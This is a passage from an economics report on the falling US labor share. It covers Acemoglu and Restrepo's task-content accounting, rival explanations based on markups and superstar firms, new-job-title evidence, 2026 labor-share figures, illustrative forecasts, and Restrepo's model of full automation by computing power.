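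The direction of research provides a test specific to Acemoglu and Restrepo's model. If their correction works, the reward for creating new tasks should rise relative to the reward for automating existing ones after a wave of automation, and patents and research budgets should shift toward new tasks. If the labor share fell for a long time while research kept moving toward automation, either automating tasks would have become permanently easier, as in Corollary 2, or the conditions for the correction would not hold.

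## The United States record since 1947 and forecasts of the labor share

In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo use changes in the labor shares of American industries to estimate the balance between the tasks machines take over and the new tasks people take up. The estimate is indirect because no statistical agency counts these tasks.

### How the accounting works

The method rearranges their formula for the labor share. If prices and an industry's labor share are known, the change in task content is what remains:

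task content effect = change in labor share − (1 − σ) × capital share × change in relative labor cost.

All changes are in percent. Labor cost here means the wage relative to the rental rate, adjusted for general improvements in the productivity of labor and capital. Acemoglu and Restrepo set the elasticity of substitution, σ, at 0.8.

Suppose an industry's labor share falls from 60 to 57 percent in five years, a drop of 5 percent, while labor becomes 10 percent more expensive relative to capital. With an elasticity of 0.8, the higher cost of labor should have raised the share by 0.2 × 0.4 × 10, or 0.8 percent. The method therefore attributes a loss of 5.8 percent to task content, or nearly 1.2 percent a year. Prices make little difference at this elasticity, so the method attributes most of any change in an industry's labor share to task content.

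Acemoglu and Restrepo count a fall in an industry's task content as displacement and a rise as reinstatement. They average changes over five-year periods, assuming that an industry mainly automates or mainly creates tasks within each period, and weight industries by their share of the national wage bill. If task content falls 1.4 percent a year in industries with half the wage bill and rises 0.7 percent a year in the rest, displacement is 0.70 percent a year and reinstatement is 0.35 percent. If an industry does both in the same period, only the difference is counted, so both estimates are too low, but the net effect is unchanged.

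| | 1947–1987 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Industries | 43 | 61 |
| Displacement, per year | −0.48% | −0.70% |
| Reinstatement, per year | +0.47% | +0.35% |
| Net change in labor demand, per year | −0.01% | −0.35% |

From 1947 to 1987, displacement and reinstatement almost exactly canceled out. Over the next thirty years, the net loss totaled about 10 percent of labor demand. Faster displacement accounts for roughly two thirds of the deterioration between the two periods, and weaker reinstatement for the rest. Displacement accelerated most in manufacturing.

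In the full model, a temporary burst of automation would have led to stronger reinstatement, but reinstatement weakened for three decades. If the estimates are right, a lasting change that made automation easier relative to creating new tasks fits them better than a temporary burst does.

The estimates also correlate with more direct measures of technology. Task content fell more in industries that installed more robots and rose more in industries with more new job titles. So the estimates reflect automation and new tasks to some extent, but a correlation across industries does not show how much of the 0.35 percent a year comes from them.

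### Markups and employer power

The task content effect is a residual, so it includes anything besides measured prices that changes the labor share. Acemoglu and Restrepo concede that it includes changes in markups (the margin between a firm's prices and its costs) and in employers' power to hold down wages.

A small rise in markups can produce a large measured displacement effect. Suppose wages are 66 percent of an industry's costs and firms charge 10 percent above cost. Labor then receives 60 percent of the industry's income. If the markup rises to 15 percent, labor receives 57.4 percent, although people and machines do the same tasks as before. The method would count this fall as a displacement effect of more than 4 percent, equal to over twelve years of net loss at the post-1987 rate.

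The strongest rival explanation of the falling labor share is the rise of dominant firms. Autor, Dorn and colleagues, in *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (2020), found that the labor share fell most in industries where sales became most concentrated. Most of the decline came from the growth of firms that already had low labor shares, and the typical firm's labor share changed little. Simcha Barkai's *Declining Labor and Capital Shares* (2020) more directly challenges the automation explanation. If machines had replaced workers, payments to capital should have risen as a share of income. Barkai estimated these payments for American corporations outside finance by multiplying the value of their capital by the return that investors required. He found that capital's share had fallen along with labor's since the 1980s, and that pure profit had grown.

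Neither finding rules out automation. Firms that automate can cut their prices and take business from competitors, which also shifts sales toward firms with low labor shares. In *Competing with Robots* (2020), Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo found this pattern among French manufacturers that bought robots. Barkai's result depends on the required return, which nobody observes directly, and on counting all capital. Some of what looks like profit could be a return on software and know-how that the statistics miss.

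Wages can also help separate the explanations, because there is no obvious reason for higher markups to hurt only workers who do routine tasks. In *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality* (2022), Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute between 50 and 70 percent of the changes in the American wage structure since 1980 to falling relative wages among groups that specialized in routine tasks in rapidly automating industries. This is good evidence that displacement was large. But markups may also have risen, and if they did, the true net shift of tasks away from labor was smaller than 0.35 percent a year.

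### Evidence from new job titles

Job titles provide evidence on new work that does not depend on the labor share. In *New Frontiers* (2024), Autor, Chin and colleagues compared successive editions of the Census Bureau's index of occupations to find new titles, such as conference planner and wind turbine technician. About 60 percent of American workers in 2018 did kinds of work that had appeared since 1940. Until 1980, much of the new work was in middle-paid production and clerical jobs. Since then, it has mostly been in highly paid professions and, to a lesser extent, in low-paid services.

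They also matched the text of patents to occupations. They counted a patent as augmenting an occupation if it resembled what the occupation produces, and as automating it if it resembled the tasks its workers do. New job titles appeared where augmenting patents were common, and automating patents slowed their appearance. Automation reduced the demand for labor more strongly after 1980 than before, but augmentation did not raise it more strongly. The timing of this change broadly agrees with the 2019 estimates, and markups cannot explain it.

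New job titles make it more credible that reinstatement happens, but they do not confirm that it raised labor demand by 0.47 percent a year before 1987 and 0.35 percent afterward. A new title can be a new name for old work, and the number of people in new jobs does not determine their share of income.

### A record low in 2026

The official labor share has fallen much further since 2017. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) put it at 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. In the same series, the share was about 65 percent in the early 1950s, according to Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed. *A new low for American workers* (Crosby 2026) gives 63.9 percent for early 2000, so nearly all of the decline came after that. Since then the share has fallen by an average of 0.7 percent a year, twice the net rate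 that Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated for 1987–2017.

The two rates measure slightly different things. The official series covers businesses outside farming, which produce about three quarters of GDP, and includes an estimate of what the self-employed earn for their work. It also changes when the economy shifts between industries with high and low labor shares, an effect the 2019 method separates out.

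The latest drop is also too fast for automation to be the main cause. In the business sector as a whole, labor costs per unit of output rose 1.4 percent in the year to the second quarter of 2026, while the price of that output rose 4.7 percent. Labor's share of each dollar of sales therefore fell by about 3 percent, as much as nine years of net task loss would have lowered it at the earlier rate. Profits per unit at corporations outside finance rose 17.8 percent over the same period. Firms raised prices much faster than wages, which can happen without any change in who does which task.

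The labor share probably fell again in the third quarter of 2026. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports that labor costs per unit of output outside farming fell at an annual rate of 0.7 percent, which lowers the labor share unless prices fall at least as fast. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) cites a separate Commerce Department measure covering the whole economy, in which pay and benefits were 49.6 percent of gross domestic income that quarter. That puts 2026 on course to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half.

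### Forecasts depend on the balance of two rates

The task framework gives only conditional forecasts, because the path of the labor share depends on how fast automation and new tasks advance. The table shows how a labor share of 60 percent would change over twenty years at different rates. The figures are illustrative calculations that assume no change in markups, relative prices or the mix of industries.

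| Assumption | Labor share after 20 years |
|---|---|
| Displacement and reinstatement as in 1947–1987 | 60% |
| Both as in 1987–2017 | 56% |
| Displacement as in 1987–2017, half the reinstatement | 54% |
| Displacement as in 1987–2017, no reinstatement | 52% |
| Twice the displacement of 1987–2017, same reinstatement | 49% |

Even if no new tasks were created, twenty years of displacement at the recent rate would lower the labor share by only 8 percentage points. Forecasts of a much lower share therefore depend on the assumption that automation accelerates.

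Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2025) assumes only modest automation. In his calculation, about a fifth of tasks are exposed to AI, and firms find it profitable to automate 23 percent of those within ten years, or 4.6 percent of all tasks. He predicts a productivity gain of at most 0.66 percent over the decade and a wider gap between capital and labor income. If machines took over those tasks entirely, a simple count of tasks implies that a labor share of 60 percent would fall to about 57 percent. That decline is smaller than the one a decade of displacement would cause at the 1987–2017 rate.

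Acemoglu based his forecast on early evidence, taking the cost savings from experiments with the first chatbots and the 23 percent from a study of computer vision. AI agents that complete whole projects can take on tasks he left out as too difficult, so his figures now look low.

In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, Wossnig (2026) models an economy in which capital takes over a growing share of tasks. Labor's share of income ends near 40 percent if no new tasks appear and near 60 percent if new tasks fully offset automation. Wossnig presents these results as comparisons under stated assumptions, not point forecasts. To go from 60 to 40 percent within twenty years, the labor share would have to fall by 2 percent a year, nearly six times the net rate of 1987–2017.

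The simulation also separates the return on machines from the license fees that owners of AI models collect. These fees are about an eighth of output in the main runs, but could rise to a quarter if the owners' pricing power grows with automation. Higher fees would leave less for workers even if they kept all their remaining tasks, and the 2019 method would again count the loss as displacement.

### When computing power can do all work

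Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, considers an economy in which AI can do everything people do. He assumes that each kind of work takes a finite amount of computing power to replicate, however large, and that the total supply of computing power grows without limit. For physical work, he counts the energy needed to run machines as part of computing power.

Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which does not. Energy production and logistics might be bottlenecks, while crafts and live performance might be supplementary. If a bottleneck task could be done only by people, it would limit the rest of the economy as computing power grew, and its price would rise until automating it became worthwhile. The economy therefore eventually automates every bottleneck, though people can still work alongside the machines.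 Some supplementary work may always be left to people because automating it is never worth the computing power.

Once machines can do all bottleneck work, a worker adds to output in the same way as extra computing power. In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck, output is

Y = A × (Q + H),

where Q is the supply of computing power, H is the amount it would take to replicate all human work, and A is the output from one unit. The wage is A times the computing power that one worker saves, and the labor share is H/(Q + H).

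If 100 workers have jobs that would each need 10 units of computing power, and each unit produces $5,000 of output a year, then H is 1,000.

| Computing power (units) | Output per year | Wage | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $10 million | $50,000 | 50% |
| 9,000 | $50 million | $50,000 | 10% |
| 99,000 | $500 million | $50,000 | 1% |

The wage stays positive because computing power is always scarce. A worker who does a job frees 10 units of computing power that produce $50,000 elsewhere, and competition among employers raises the wage to that amount. It goes no higher because a firm could use the 10 units instead of hiring the worker. The owners of computing power receive all the growth.

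This limit also applies to supplementary work. If a musician's pay rose above the cost of the computing power that could replace her, firms would automate her work.

By Restrepo's rough figures, a human brain performs the equivalent of perhaps 10^15 to 10^18 operations a second, and all the world's computers can perform about 10^21. The computing power of 8 billion people (H) is then thousands to millions of times that of the computers (Q). If Q doubled every year, it would equal H in 13 to 23 years, and the formula would then give a labor share of 50 percent. Each further doubling would cut the share nearly in half. The share would reach 50 percent sooner if AI needed less computing power than a brain to do the same work.

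Restrepo also shows that total wages cannot end up below their level before AI. Any group of workers could set up a zone without AI and produce what they did before, so in a competitive economy they must earn at least as much outside it. This holds for workers as a whole, but wages in individual occupations can fall. When engineers suddenly learn to automate the last task in an occupation, its workers lose their scarcity premium and their wage drops at once to the computing cost.

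### Objections to a labor share of zero

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, question whether computing power and labor are the only inputs that matter. If growth also needs rare minerals, land or energy that AI cannot make plentiful, output will not keep rising in proportion to computing power. Such scarcity weakens the case for growth more than the case for a vanishing labor share, since the owners of the scarce inputs would collect the income. As Restrepo acknowledges, it also weakens the guarantee on wages, because a zone without AI would compete with AI firms for the same land and energy.

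Thompson and colleagues also point out that people spend their money differently as they get richer, with more going to health care, education and entertainment, and that Restrepo's production function does not allow for this. Some of that spending may be for the human involvement itself, as in professional sports, where the audience wants to see people struggle and win. If such spending grew as fast as the economy, labor would keep a positive share however cheap computing became. Restrepo assumes instead that enough computing power can make up for any missing human touch, and discusses a tireless AI therapist that knows the patient perfectly. This assumption may be right for therapy, but it is harder to believe for sports such as marathon running.

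Computing power may also stop growing. Thompson and colleagues report that the annual improvement in microprocessor performance per dollar fell from 48 percent in 1994–2004 to 8 percent in 2008–2013. Better algorithms have offset much of this slowdown, but they too have theoretical limits. If automating the remaining tasks stays too expensive, firms will have little reason to buy more computing power, and its supply could level off. If it leveled off at four times the human equivalent, for instance, labor would keep 20 percent of income.

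Physical work that takes many resources to automate could also keep labor's share of income above zero, but only under certain conditions. If replacing a nurse takes 50 units of computing power and energy and replacing an office worker takes 10, the nurse can earn five times as much, but labor's share still goes to zero as long as the supply of those resources keeps growing. The share stays positive if the supply of robots and energy levels off, if the resources needed to replace each worker keep growing as fast as the economy, or if some indispensable physical task remains impossible to automate.

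The gain to workers also depends on the starting point. Restrepo compares full automation with an economy that has no AI or computing power. Thompson and colleagues doubt that workers would also gain relative to today, when computers already do part of the work and raise the value of the rest. They add that owners of AI could gain enough political power to stop paying workers what they contribute.

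### Will people keep the advantage in new tasks?

Forecasts based on past reinstatement assume that people will remain better than machines at new tasks. The progress of AI agents makes this less certain. The *Remote Labor Index*, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often agents complete real freelance projects to a standard that evaluators judge at least as good as a professional's. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3 percent.

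The index covers existing kinds of work that people can do on a computer, so it mainly shows how fast automation can spread through known tasks. It leaves out physical work, and a person may still be cheaper than an agent for a project that the agent can complete. The agents also matter for new tasks, because a general-purpose model can attempt an unfamiliar task from written instructions on the day the task appears. By contrast, engineers have to design and program an industrial robot for each job, which gives people time in a new task before a machine can do it.

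People could still keep new tasks that involve physical skill, personal trust or legal responsibility, and new work in supervising AI may grow for a time. Even if machines took all new tasks from the start, the labor share in the illustration would be only 4 percentage points lower after twenty years. The larger risk to labor's share in these calculations is that the same general-purpose models would also speed up automation of existing work.
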